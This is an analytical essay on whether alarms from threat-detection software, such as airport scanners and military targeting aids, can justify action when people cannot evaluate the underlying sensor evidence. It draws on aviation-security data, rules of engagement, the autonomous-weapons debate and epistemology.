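# Machine Inference of Hostile Intent from Evidence People Cannot Evaluate

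## What it means to detect a threat from evidence people cannot evaluate

Automated threat detection uses software to find dangers such as weapons, bombs or impending attacks in data from scanners, cameras, radar and other sensors. Airports rely on it to search baggage, and armed forces are adopting related software to help choose targets. Often a person can check the result by looking at the same data, but when they cannot, it is hard to say how anyone knows the alarm is accurate or whether anyone may act on it.

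At an airport checkpoint, X-ray software may draw a red frame around part of a bag's image to mark a possible explosive, while a well-trained screener sees nothing wrong. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss centre that studies airport screeners, explains that screeners learn to recognise a bomb by its components, and that explosive material without the other components often looks like "a harmless organic mass". The alarm may still be correct, and the screener cannot find out by looking at the image for longer.

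Sensor evidence means measurements that no one has interpreted yet. People cannot evaluate it when a trained person, shown the same data as the machine, could not tell whether the machine's conclusion is right. How well people can evaluate evidence is a matter of degree. In a CASRA simulation, for example, screeners accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, so the images gave them some useful information.

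### From a measurement to an alarm

A scanner produces numbers, which in an X-ray machine record how strongly each part of the bag absorbed the beam and give some indication of the material. A classifier, software that sorts inputs into categories, turns those numbers into a score. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study of military software from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the usual method with the example of a missile. Developers supply examples labelled "missile", and the software builds a model from them, then measures how closely new sensor data match the model. Older systems instead apply rules that people wrote, so their results are easier to explain, but they can only handle problems that people can put into rules.

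Somebody has to choose a threshold score above which the machine raises an alarm. The choice is difficult because some harmless objects score higher than some explosives, so lowering the threshold to catch more explosives also stops more harmless bags.

The detection rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless people or objects that do. Measuring either rate requires the ground truth, meaning which people or objects are actually threats. Laboratory testers know this because they packed the bags. Checkpoint staff have to open a bag to find out, and they mostly open bags that raised alarms, so they learn much more about false alarms than about missed threats.

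CASRA simulated two settings that show the trade-off. Suppose 10,000 bags go through, 100 of them with real or simulated explosives. CASRA estimates that working screeners see roughly one or two such bags in every hundred, and the rate is that high only because airports insert stored threat images into real scans and send testers through with dummy devices.

| Setting | Explosives flagged | Explosives missed | Harmless bags flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
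|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold (86% detection, 20% false alarms) | 86 of 100 | 14 | 1,980 of 9,900 | 4% |
| Higher threshold (60% detection, 5% false alarms) | 60 of 100 | 40 | 495 of 9,900 | 11% |

CASRA treats the two settings as equally reliable, and the arithmetic supports this. If the scores of harmless and dangerous bags follow bell curves of the same width, the centres of the two curves are about 1.9 standard deviations apart in both settings. The settings differ only in the threshold someone chose for stopping a bag. Lowering it catches 26 more explosives and stops 1,485 more harmless bags, which is about 57 extra searches for each additional explosive found.

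The last column is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on both the machine and the base rate, which is how common real threats are among everything the machine screens. In CASRA's simulation, the same two settings had positive predictive values of 0.3 and 0.5, far above the 4% and 11% in the table. The values were higher because explosives were in many more than one bag in a hundred, not because the software was better. Real attackers are far rarer than testers, so outside a test the share drops much further. It can be calculated from just the base rate and the two error rates.

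The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. According to CASRA, designers usually accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer threats, but searching a fifth of all bags by hand is impractical. *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the detection standards of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. Sherman (2023) told Congress in *Aviation Security* that these standards are classified, so travellers cannot find out how many false alarms the government accepts.

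### What "threat detected" can mean

A red frame on a screen can mean that an object is present (a bag contains an explosive), that an act is under way (someone is planting a bomb), or that a person intends harm. In ordinary speech, people switch between these claims without noticing, and software can combine them too.

The ICRC contrasts two possible outputs of military software. In one, the software classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. In the other, it gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. Anyone who could walk up to the vehicle could check whether it is armoured. The second output adds judgments about whose vehicle it is, what its crew may be about to do and how to respond, but gives only one percentage for the whole output. A commander who reads "85%" cannot tell which of the judgments are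 doubtful.

A detector can correctly identify a dangerous object even when the person carrying it has no hostile intent. Sherman notes that some chemicals that could go into a homemade explosive have legitimate uses, and the ICRC points out that police officers and others may lawfully carry weapons in a war zone. Someone planning an attack, meanwhile, may be carrying nothing when they are screened. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried to find ways to identify such people. Defense Daily's *DHS S&T Begins Testing System that Screens for ‘Malintent’* describes a demonstration of sensors that might one day identify people contemplating hostile actions from changes in their bodies, including changes invisible to the naked eye.

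Each claim needs a different kind of ground truth. Opening a bag settles whether it contains an explosive. A recording may show what somebody did, but often not why. A man digging beside a road might be burying a bomb or mending a pipe. A plan to do harm is harder still to verify, and researchers have used stand-ins. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Data Collection for the Centralized Hostile Intent* (2015) describes filming trained actors at an airport in Rhode Island as they performed behaviours that the department associated with high risk. The purpose was to learn whether officers could observe those behaviours over video, and to gather footage for testing tracking software. Because the actors meant no harm, even a perfect score would have left open whether people who do mean harm behave like them.

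### Who can check an alarm, and when

How much the obscurity of the evidence matters depends on what a person can do between the alarm and the response to it.

Suppose software that monitors a school's cameras flags an object in a corridor as a rifle. A guard can easily evaluate this evidence by looking at the frame and seeing whether the object is a rifle or, say, an umbrella. The guard and the software judge the same data, and the software helps only because no guard can watch every camera all day.

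The image of a bag at a checkpoint may not help screeners, but they can open the bag. CASRA reports that in most countries a flagged bag goes automatically to a second screener, who searches it by hand. According to Sherman, a body scanner alarm can likewise lead to a pat-down of the spot and sometimes to a test for traces of explosive. Nobody has to understand why the machine raised the alarm, since a search can show whether there is a threat. A false alarm delays the passenger by some minutes and may embarrass them.

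Some countries instead ask the screener to resolve the alarm from the image and send only the bags that still look suspicious to be searched. This avoids many searches, and it makes sense for a bomb with recognisable parts. But when material looks harmless even to a trained eye, this method relies on an image that may not show enough for the screener to judge, even though a better check, searching the suitcase, is available.

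A strike from the air is the hard case because nobody in the aircraft can open the boot of the car below before acting. The people who decide may consult another sensor or an informant, and the ICRC asks for systems whose output users can cross-check against a second source. That helps, but the second source needs interpreting too, and both interpretations can rest on the same mistaken assumption. Any search of the wreck by a ground team comes too late for the people who were in the car. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the study for the ICRC, cites estimates that the time needed to find and analyse a target could shrink from hours to minutes, which would leave less time for cross-checking.

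Whether people can verify an alarm depends on how the detector is used. Soldiers at a roadblock who receive an alarm about a car could order the driver out from a distance and search the vehicle. If the same sensor were on a drone sent to carry out strikes, its alarms would be just as accurate, but nobody could verify them before the strike.

### Hostile intent in war and at the checkpoint

The US military treats "hostile intent" mostly as a threat of force rather than a state of mind. The definition comes from the Standing Rules of Engagement, the baseline orders on when American forces may use force, which commanders adapt to each mission. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US Army handbook for military lawyers, reproduces the unclassified parts. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has designated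 for protection. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of them, including a threat of force to obstruct the forces' mission. Troops may respond to either with force. They should try to de-escalate if time and circumstances permit, but the rules do not require it.

A soldier has to judge from someone's visible actions whether an attack is coming. A private wish to hurt Americans is not enough to establish hostile intent. The test is still loose, because whether force is imminent depends on all the facts known to US forces at the time, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017), a study of how states applied these ideas in Afghanistan, found that a broad reading lets soldiers respond to critical threats but can also lead them to label too many people as threats. Misjudged hostile intent has endangered civilians in Afghanistan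 and Iraq, according to the summary of an expert briefing that PHAP, an association of humanitarian workers, held with Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School. People made those misjudgements, which is a reason for caution about using human judgement as the gold standard for a machine.

The US standing rules of engagement date from 2005. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* recounts that Hegseth has publicly attacked "stupid rules of engagement". But the standing rules were still the basis of US practice in March 2026, according to *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026).

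In security screening, hostile intent (or "mal-intent") means a plan to do harm, and screeners infer it in two steps, from a behaviour to an emotion and from the emotion to a plan. Lord told Congress in *Aviation Security* (2013) that officers in a TSA programme called SPOT watched passengers for behaviour that suggested stress, fear or deception and sent some of them for extra screening. DHS hoped to automate part of this work. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Experimental Testing of Project Hostile Intent Technology* (2008) describes software that would analyse silent video of a passenger during an interview and discreetly signal the screener to ask more questions. DHS acknowledged that a hot room or a late flight could produce similar behaviour. Further questions give the screener another way to check the inference, but they are a much weaker check than opening a suitcase.

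In war, who may lawfully be attacked is a separate question from self-defence, though soldiers often confuse the two. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), from the US military academy at West Point, attributes some of the confusion to the wording of the standing rules. The law of armed conflict starts from the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Melzer (2009) interprets this treaty wording for the ICRC in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*.

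On the ICRC's reading, direct participation in hostilities consists of specific acts that meet three conditions. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of an operation that does. It must also be designed to cause the harm in support of one side against another. The ICRC's guidance, written by Melzer, is not binding law, and *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the approach in the US Defense Department's manual. Under the ICRC's test, though, correctly detecting a weapon in a civilian's hands does not establish direct participation, which depends on what that person is doing with the weapon and for whom.

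People who accept these definitions still disagree about when anyone may act on an alarm. Some hold that if a detector has proved reliable in realistic tests, nobody needs to understand its evidence. Others hold that a person must be able to judge the evidence before anyone suffers serious harm because of it. A third group argues that sensors can detect objects but not intentions, so neither good test results nor careful review can make a detected object proof of what somebody means to do.

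## The view that tested accuracy is enough

The fullest case for trusting a well-tested machine comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. An alarm does less, since a person decides whether to act on it, but it raises the same question of whether a machine can pick out dangerous people without understanding them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that it cannot, because a soldier has to understand the intentions behind a person's actions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, and a robot could not do that.

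The most thorough reply is *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) by Heller, who teaches international law at the University of Copenhagen. He argues against the critics that lawful targeting seldom depends on knowing what someone is thinking, and that soldiers are bad at judging this anyway. He expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law of armed conflict better than people do, and thinks that if they do, no objection based on consequences will remain.

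### Signs and acts instead of states of mind

The easiest case is an enemy soldier in uniform, because the attacker only has to recognise the uniform. Opposing forces may attack him whatever he intends, anywhere and at any time, even when he is asleep, unless he has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight.

Some critics object that surrender is harder to recognise because it means recognising an intention. Heller replies that the treaty protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". A soldier who wants to surrender but keeps firing remains a lawful target. Once he puts his hands up, the enemy may not shoot him unless he does something hostile, even if they suspect a trick. The ICRC's commentary lists the usual ways of expressing surrender, such as laying down weapons and raising both hands, or waving a white flag, so software has to recognise a small set of gestures.

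Some surrenders are tricks, but Heller points out that these tricks fool people too, and that soldiers would have stopped using them long ago if they didn't. A soldier who suspects a trick has to judge by the other man's actions, such as reaching for the rifle he put down. A machine might detect that just as quickly, and it can wait longer before firing because it cannot be killed.

The critics have a stronger case when it comes to civilians who join in the fighting. One of the ICRC's conditions for direct participation is that the act be designed to support one side. The guidance explains that this refers to the "objective purpose of the act", which it separates from anyone's state of mind. Someone who carries ammunition to troops at the front is taking a direct part in hostilities whether he does it gladly or in distress.

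This is persuasive as a reading of the law. But a bystander could see uniforms, raised hands and ammunition boxes, so a person watching the same footage could correct the machine. Driving a hidden bomb towards a checkpoint is also an act with an objective purpose, but the driver's outward behaviour may not show it. Wood (2026), who studies the ethics of military technology in Hamburg, largely agrees with Heller in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* but admits this gap. He lists laying improvised explosive devices among the acts that can count as direct participation but are hard to detect. He suggests that a cautious targeting program would treat everyone in such cases as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence.

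### The children with toy guns

Human Rights Watch illustrated its argument with a mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise that she was afraid and they were playing, while a robot in the soldier's place might detect two armed people and a third person running towards it.

Heller first considers the case where the guns look like toys. He argues that the only question then is whether they are real, and that the children's feelings are irrelevant. He thinks machines are well suited to answering this question, and cites PatScan, a threat-detection product that he says can recognise certain weapons, such as semi-automatic assault rifles, with nearly 95% certainty. This figure is weak evidence, because it describes a commercial product and comes without a false-alarm rate or an account of the test conditions.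 "Certainty" might also mean the software's confidence score rather than the share of weapons it found. And recognising rifles is a different task from telling a rifle from a good imitation.

If the toys are perfect imitations, Heller expects their appearance to fool both people and machines, which leaves the mother's words as the best evidence. A machine that translates has the advantage if she shouts "put your toys down" in a language the soldier does not speak. Heller concedes that if she shouts nothing so clear, a person would be better at understanding that she fears a terrible misunderstanding and at seeing that the children are playing.

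Heller then changes the soldier to a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has recently watched a close friend die, and meets two fifteen-year-olds in the middle of a loud, hot battle. To hold his fire, he has to recognize fear in the mother's face, see the pointed guns as play, infer that nobody is attacking him and lower his weapon in time. Heller thinks the recruit is very likely to get at least one of these wrong. So people have an ability that machines lack, but anyone comparing the two needs to know how often people use it successfully under fire.

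### How soldiers perform

Much of the evidence on that comes from psychology. In experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues, participants glimpsed Black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects such as phones, and had to decide quickly whether to shoot. They shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Heller notes that participants could tell armed from unarmed men equally well whatever the men's race, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. Prejudice had lowered their threshold, much as an operator might lower a scanner's. When Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues made police officers anxious and then showed them suspects who were either armed or surrendering, the officers' error rate almost doubled, to nearly 20%.

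Heller also gives an example closer to the problem of judging sensor evidence. Naval officers trained in air defence assessed approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations, using radar emissions, flight schedules, replies to radio warnings, and changes in height and speed. They ignored base rates, and the order in which evidence arrived strongly affected their judgement. They also recalled more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers were as prone to these biases as trainees.

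People have also misjudged hostile intent in real cases. Schmitt and Thurnher recall in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing. In *Warriors and War Algorithms* (2020), Thorne, a US Air Force officer, retells a Marine's account of two shootings. The Marine's unit killed a civilian who seemed to be throwing a grenade but was holding a shoe, and a young girl in a car that they mistook for a car bomb.

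People make dreadful mistakes about hidden threats, but whether a machine would have made fewer depends on what it was measuring. The computers on the *Vincennes* reported altitude correctly, which instruments measure directly, but no instrument directly measures whether a car is a bomb. Heller's comparison is also lopsided because it sets frightened, exhausted people against machines at their advertised best. His main accuracy figure for machines, besides the PatScan one, is about 95%, from a system that sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothes. Identifying uniforms in smoke and mud is harder. Thorne draws a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence and recommends pairing a human analyst with the software.

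### Certification in place of control

Many critics would allow autonomous weapons only under "meaningful human control". One common definition requires a person with full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a quick way to call off the attack. Heller objects that this puts a person back in the part of the process where people do worst. Supervisors tend to accept what a machine tells them, and warning them that it makes mistakes can lead them to ignore it when it is right. Watching a screen constantly wears them out, but if they relax, they may have to make a hard judgement within seconds. He expects control to become impossible once weapons attack in fast-moving swarms.

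Heller would replace it with "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from M.L. Cummings. Before deploying the weapon, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers could. These people have biases too, but they also have time, rest and colleagues who can challenge them. In his view they are the ones who decide to kill, since the machine only carries out their instructions, and he thinks critics exaggerate how hard it is to hold anyone criminally responsible.

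Certifying a bomb detector would mean testing it on many vehicles and deciding in advance where soldiers may rely on it, at what threshold and for what response. Nobody at the roadblock would then have to second-guess the alarm. But the certifiers judge a type of situation and never see the particular car. They may not have thought of the farmer everyone in the patrol knows, who drives past with fertiliser every week.

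When people cannot evaluate the evidence, a detector is best compared with what soldiers would do without one, such as keeping their distance, questioning the driver and searching the car. Comparing it with a soldier who looks at raw radar data is less useful, because he can only guess and almost any working detector would outperform him. A machine could read radar far better than people and still lead to worse decisions than soldiers would make by taking those precautions.

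### Judging the use rather than the weapon

Certification applies to a particular mission, and the law mostly does too. Schmitt and Thurnher, then teaching at the US Naval War College, distinguish weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as those that nobody can aim, from lawful weapons that people use unlawfully. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to use against military targets in cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians might lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, but one meant for cities must be able to tell them apart.

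Wood similarly argues that the rule of distinction governs attacks, not equipment, and extends the argument with an imaginary command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work there alongside military staff. An attacker can drop a bomb that will kill everyone inside, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The attacker knows that the drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, and expects it to kill three to five civilians. The law requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce civilian deaths. Wood therefore concludes that, if the attack is lawful at all, the attacker must normally choose the drone despite its mistakes.

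One objection is that the bomb would kill the civilians incidentally, while the drone would single them out and shoot them. Wood replies that a drone is not an agent and does not attack anybody. The attacker directs it at the command centre, just as he would the bomb, and can predict roughly what it will do. Wood acknowledges that this part of his argument is controversial.

Even if he is right about the example, it depends on everyone already knowing that the building is a command centre. The drone's errors add to the harm done by an attack that is justified on other grounds. But when a sensor flags a car as carrying a bomb, the alarm may be the only reason to think there is a military target, and if it is false, the attack kills civilians for nothing. Showing that one weapon is more precise than another does not help justify the attack, because the alternative is to leave the car alone.

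### Sensors that outdo human senses

Soldiers who rely only on what they can see for themselves give up much of what instruments can detect. Schmitt and Thurnher list what modern sensors can establish about an object, including its shape, size, speed, means of propulsion and material. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues, partly from such technical progress, that robots could come to behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, and that even an imperfect improvement could mean fewer civilian casualties. He says robots could carry a wider range of sensors than people are born with, including radar that penetrates walls and instruments that pick up sounds and ground vibrations. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure.

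Through-wall radar produces evidence that a soldier may be unable to evaluate, so Arkin's argument applies directly to hidden threats. But better sensors help only with questions that sensor data can settle. Schmitt and Thurnher admitted in 2013 that software for recognising gestures and intentions was still at an early stage. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, Arkin wrote that ethical robots were not a short-term goal for the conflicts of the day, which were typically counterinsurgencies. He expected them to take considerable time and effort, and intended them for wars between states and for tightly limited situations. His proposal therefore excludes, at least for now, wars in which fighters hide bombs among civilians.

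In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to using human performance as the standard. He argues that it relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist morality, which judges acts by their results. Soldiers may owe the people they target something besides a low error rate. Still, Heller quotes Sparrow as conceding that if autonomous weapons killed fewer noncombatants than human troops, there would be "a strong consequentialist case" for using them.

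Schmitt and Thurnher suggest judging whether a machine is sure enough to attack by asking if a reasonable human attacker would go ahead with the same information. This test works for a blurred photograph but not for evidence people cannot evaluate, because a reasonable attacker with only the raw radar data would not know what to do. To apply the test here, one would have to tell the attacker how often the detector has been right and how rare bombs are on that road. He would then be relying on a track record instead of his own reading of the evidence.

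### Reliability as a justification

Philosophers have long argued about whether a track record is enough to justify a belief. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) set out reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. For example, most people recognise a friend's face without being able to say which features they went by, and their belief is still reasonable.

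Laurence BonJour replied in 1980 with the story of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anybody else has such a power. One day Norman becomes convinced that the US president is in New York. He is right, but he has no reason to trust the conviction, and it seems irrational of him to hold it. A soldier with an untested detector is in much the same position, even if the detector is excellent. Testing would give the soldier the reason that Norman lacks, so the view that *tested* accuracy is enough avoids this objection to pure reliabilism.

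Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted the theory to computers as "computational reliabilism" in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They accept that nobody can follow every step of a complex simulation, and name four other grounds for trusting its results: checks that the program does what its developers meant it to do and that its results fit the facts, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the record of earlier successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this to medical AI. They doubt that more transparency would remove the need for trust, because somebody would also have to establish the reliability of any tool that explains an algorithm.

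Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies people's moods. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, checking that something works can matter more than explaining how. In his view, insisting on an explainable system over a more accurate one could harm patients.

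In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe software that learned from hospital records that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying of pneumonia. The pattern appeared in the records because doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that used the software to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger, yet the mistake would have improved the software's score on an accuracy test using the same records. The researchers noticed it because one of their models consisted of rules that people could read. They decided against a more accurate neural network, which might have contained similar errors that nobody could see.

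A defender of London's view can fairly say that the test was at fault. Records of treated patients were the wrong evidence for deciding who needs treatment, and a trial of the software in use would have revealed the problem. But patients might have died before the trial revealed it. People who could read the rules found the problem beforehand, which suggests that understanding part of a system can help testers see which tests they have missed.

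Durán and Jongsma also put a limit on what reliability can justify. It can give a doctor good reason to believe a diagnosis, but deciding what to do about it takes further thought. Similarly, when a system raises an alarm about a car, its good test record might justify soldiers in believing that the car probably contains explosives, and in closing the road, without justifying them in destroying the car.

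### Reliable under which conditions?

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, 1998) raises a more awkward problem for this view. The process behind any single judgement belongs to many types, and each type can have its own error rate. Suppose engineers test a vehicle scanner on 900 cars at a desert checkpoint and 100 in a crowded city. It misjudges 2% of the desert cars and 20% of the city cars, or 38 of the 1,000, so its overall accuracy is about 96%. A city patrol that trusted this figure would underestimate the scanner's errors, since it misjudges one car in five there.

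Quoting the city figure instead is clearly better, but that figure still combines vans with cars and wet days with dry ones. Engineers could keep subdividing until each category held a single vehicle and the error rate was meaningless. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and that takes some knowledge of how the scanner works, or at least of what tends to cause its errors. So although soldiers may not need to understand the evidence behind each alarm, the people who vouch for the detector need to understand something about it.

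Supporters of the view mostly accept that a system must be shown to work for its particular use. Heller would require certifiers to show that a weapon can carry out the mission at hand, and Wood asks whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission rather than in general. London would confine medical systems to tasks for which someone has verified their accuracy. Schmitt and Thurnher quote a 2012 US policy requiring commanders to understand how autonomous weapons perform in "realistic operational conditions", including how an adversary's actions might affect them.

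The view that tested accuracy is enough assumes that someone has measured the machine's reliability in conditions like those where people will use it. An airport can keep checking its detector's reliability with dummy bombs. An army that has just moved into a new town has no comparable supply of test cases, and its enemy may change methods after learning that the army has a detector.

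## The view that a person must be able to judge the evidence

Suppose that soldiers who trusted a vehicle scanner stopped as many bombs as soldiers who trusted their own eyes, and destroyed a tenth as many harmless cars. Some lawyers and campaigners would still object to destroying a car because of an alarm that nobody could assess. They can object without believing that people are good at spotting bombs, because their arguments are based on the law of armed conflict, the reasons an attacker owes the people attacked, the unusual cases that tests leave out, and human dignity. A very accurate machine weakens some of these arguments much more than others.

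People who hold this view have written mostly about autonomous weapons. A soldier who receives an alarm about a car can at least look at the sensor evidence before acting. But if the evidence means nothing to him and he knows nothing else about the car, looking adds very little, so many of the same arguments apply.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC counts the duty as customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified the treaty. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations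 into account. Commanders must use information from all reasonably available sources and keep gathering it until they launch the attack.

The duty as worded requires effort, but it does not specify a method or mention understanding the evidence. A commander who had an excellent bomb detector and ignored it because nobody could read its data might breach the duty by leaving out an available source. On the wording alone, using the best available means of checking seems to matter more than whether a person can follow it.

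But "everything feasible" also means that an attacker who has made one good check must still make a second if it can. The ICRC argues that a weapon's technical features do not fulfil the duty by themselves, and that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify skipping a precaution that another weapon or method would have allowed. By the same reasoning, if an army could have stopped a flagged car at a roadblock and searched it, it cannot be excused because its drone could not search the boot.

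The case is harder when the alarm is the only evidence. Military decision support systems are software that recommends an assessment or action to a person who formally decides. In its comments on these systems, the ICRC calls it "unlikely" that commanders could meet their obligations by relying on a single output to decide whether something is a military objective. It does not rule this out, and it names no level of accuracy at which one output would be enough. Under the protocol, attackers who are in doubt must also presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a car, is not contributing to the fighting. An alarm would have to overcome that presumption, and because very few cars carry bombs, even a good detector can leave considerable doubt.

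The ICRC also holds that people must make the legal decision. Some of the rules expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and states and armed groups can act only through people. The ICRC adds that the decision depends on context. A tank is a military objective by its nature and stays one, but a civilian vehicle becomes one only through its location, purpose or use, for instance while it carries soldiers to the front, and it regains its protection afterwards. An autonomous weapon that searches for the type of truck enemy soldiers have taken over might therefore hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A car with a bomb in it is the same sort of target, because only its present use distinguishes it from other cars.

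### Knowing the system and reading the evidence

The ICRC's most severe language concerns opaque weapons. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, the ICRC considers using it "tantamount to blind firing" and therefore indiscriminate. Its position paper says users must know how the sensors work, what the target profile (the pattern that triggers a strike) contains, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception might affect performance. This is less demanding than requiring someone to be able to read the evidence. The ICRC compares it with knowing whether a guided bomb steers by GPS or by laser. Crews aren't expected to check the GPS calculations, but they need to know which system the bomb uses because the enemy can interfere with each in different ways.

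A soldier could meet this standard with a radar detector whose raw data he cannot read, if he knew what it measured and when it tended to go wrong. An army might fail the standard if it bought a detector whose supplier did not disclose how it worked, but the standard is still much easier to meet than one that requires soldiers to judge each alarm on the evidence.

The campaign groups ask for something similar, which they call "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation named after the protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013. Its briefing note for the March 2025 round of UN talks, Article 36 (2025), calls the link between legal compliance and human control and judgement central to the draft text. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the exact term as less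 important than the substance, and asks for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control. It also asks negotiators to restore a requirement that the effects of these weapons be explainable "to those responsible for their use". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from an international coalition of campaign groups, calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of control, though a user could have that understanding without being able to judge the evidence the system relies on.

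The ICRC's comments on decision support come closest to the stricter view. The ICRC asks that users be able to "understand and challenge" the software's output, with enough time to deliberate and the practical freedom to disregard it. Users can challenge an alarm either by rereading the data and reaching a different conclusion or by bringing in different information. Only the second is possible when people cannot evaluate the evidence, and it fits the ICRC's advice to cross-check against another source.

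The legal argument supports a narrower requirement than the one people usually use it to defend. Attackers must know their detector well enough to tell when they can rely on it, and must make every other feasible check. A duty to be able to reach the machine's conclusion without its help is much harder to find in the law.

### Reasons that someone can answer

The argument from reasons sets a stricter standard than the law does. *Targeting people*, Maya Brehm's 2019 policy note for Article 36, reports the view that killing has to be intentional to be meaningful, which requires a person who understands the act and has a reason for it. Someone should be able to give a "concise, intelligible account" of how the inputs led the software to its classification. Without one, lawyers cannot review the attack properly and relatives cannot find out the truth. Brehm adds that it is unfair to hold a person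 formally responsible for a decision they could not properly understand.

If soldiers destroy a car because it sat low on its springs and the driver ignored their signals, his family can answer both points, perhaps by explaining that he was carrying cement and was deaf. If the soldiers' only reason is that a scanner's score passed a threshold, the family has nothing to answer, because nobody can tell them what produced the score.

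A defender of tested accuracy could say that the scanner's alarm about this car is itself a good reason, because in realistic tests its alarms have nearly always been right. The family can contest that too, by attacking the tests. But they cannot contest it by saying anything about the man who died, and this is what troubles people about purely statistical evidence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the standard example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people are watching a rodeo and only 499 of them paid. Any given spectator is therefore slightly more likely than not to have climbed over the fence, yet it seems wrong for a court to make him pay on that basis.

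The scanner's alarm is better evidence than Cohen's head count because the scanner measured this car. The alarm is more like the testimony of a witness who is usually right but can never say how he knows. A profile that flagged young men driving alone in a certain model of van would be much closer to the head count at the rodeo.

War limits this argument. Armies do not explain a strike to its target beforehand, enemy soldiers are lawful targets simply because they are enemy soldiers, and commanders keep much intelligence secret even after a strike. At most, the argument supports requiring someone on the attacking side to examine the reasons before the strike and be able to state them afterwards. It is stronger at a checkpoint or in a detention hearing, where the person is still alive and can object.

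Greater accuracy does not refute the argument, since each person wrongly harmed is still owed an explanation. But the more accurate the scanner is, the more people are harmed by insisting on one. If trusting the scanner spared nine of every ten harmless cars that soldiers would otherwise have destroyed, it would be hard to explain to the people in those nine cars why they should die so that the army can give reasons for its attacks.

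### Cases unlike the tests

The practical argument is that only someone who understands the evidence can notice when a case differs from those used in testing. The ICRC warns that systems that learn from examples can fail in ways testing cannot anticipate, and that a deliberately unpredictable enemy can quickly make the training examples obsolete. It adds that an early error may spread through every later step of the analysis.

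This argument doesn't apply to the imaginary scanner, whose record on real streets includes the unusual cases by definition. But nobody can know in advance that a real scanner will handle such cases, since next month's cars may differ from the ones in the tests. In practice this is the most persuasive of the four arguments, and it gives a reason to doubt that the scanner is as accurate as claimed.

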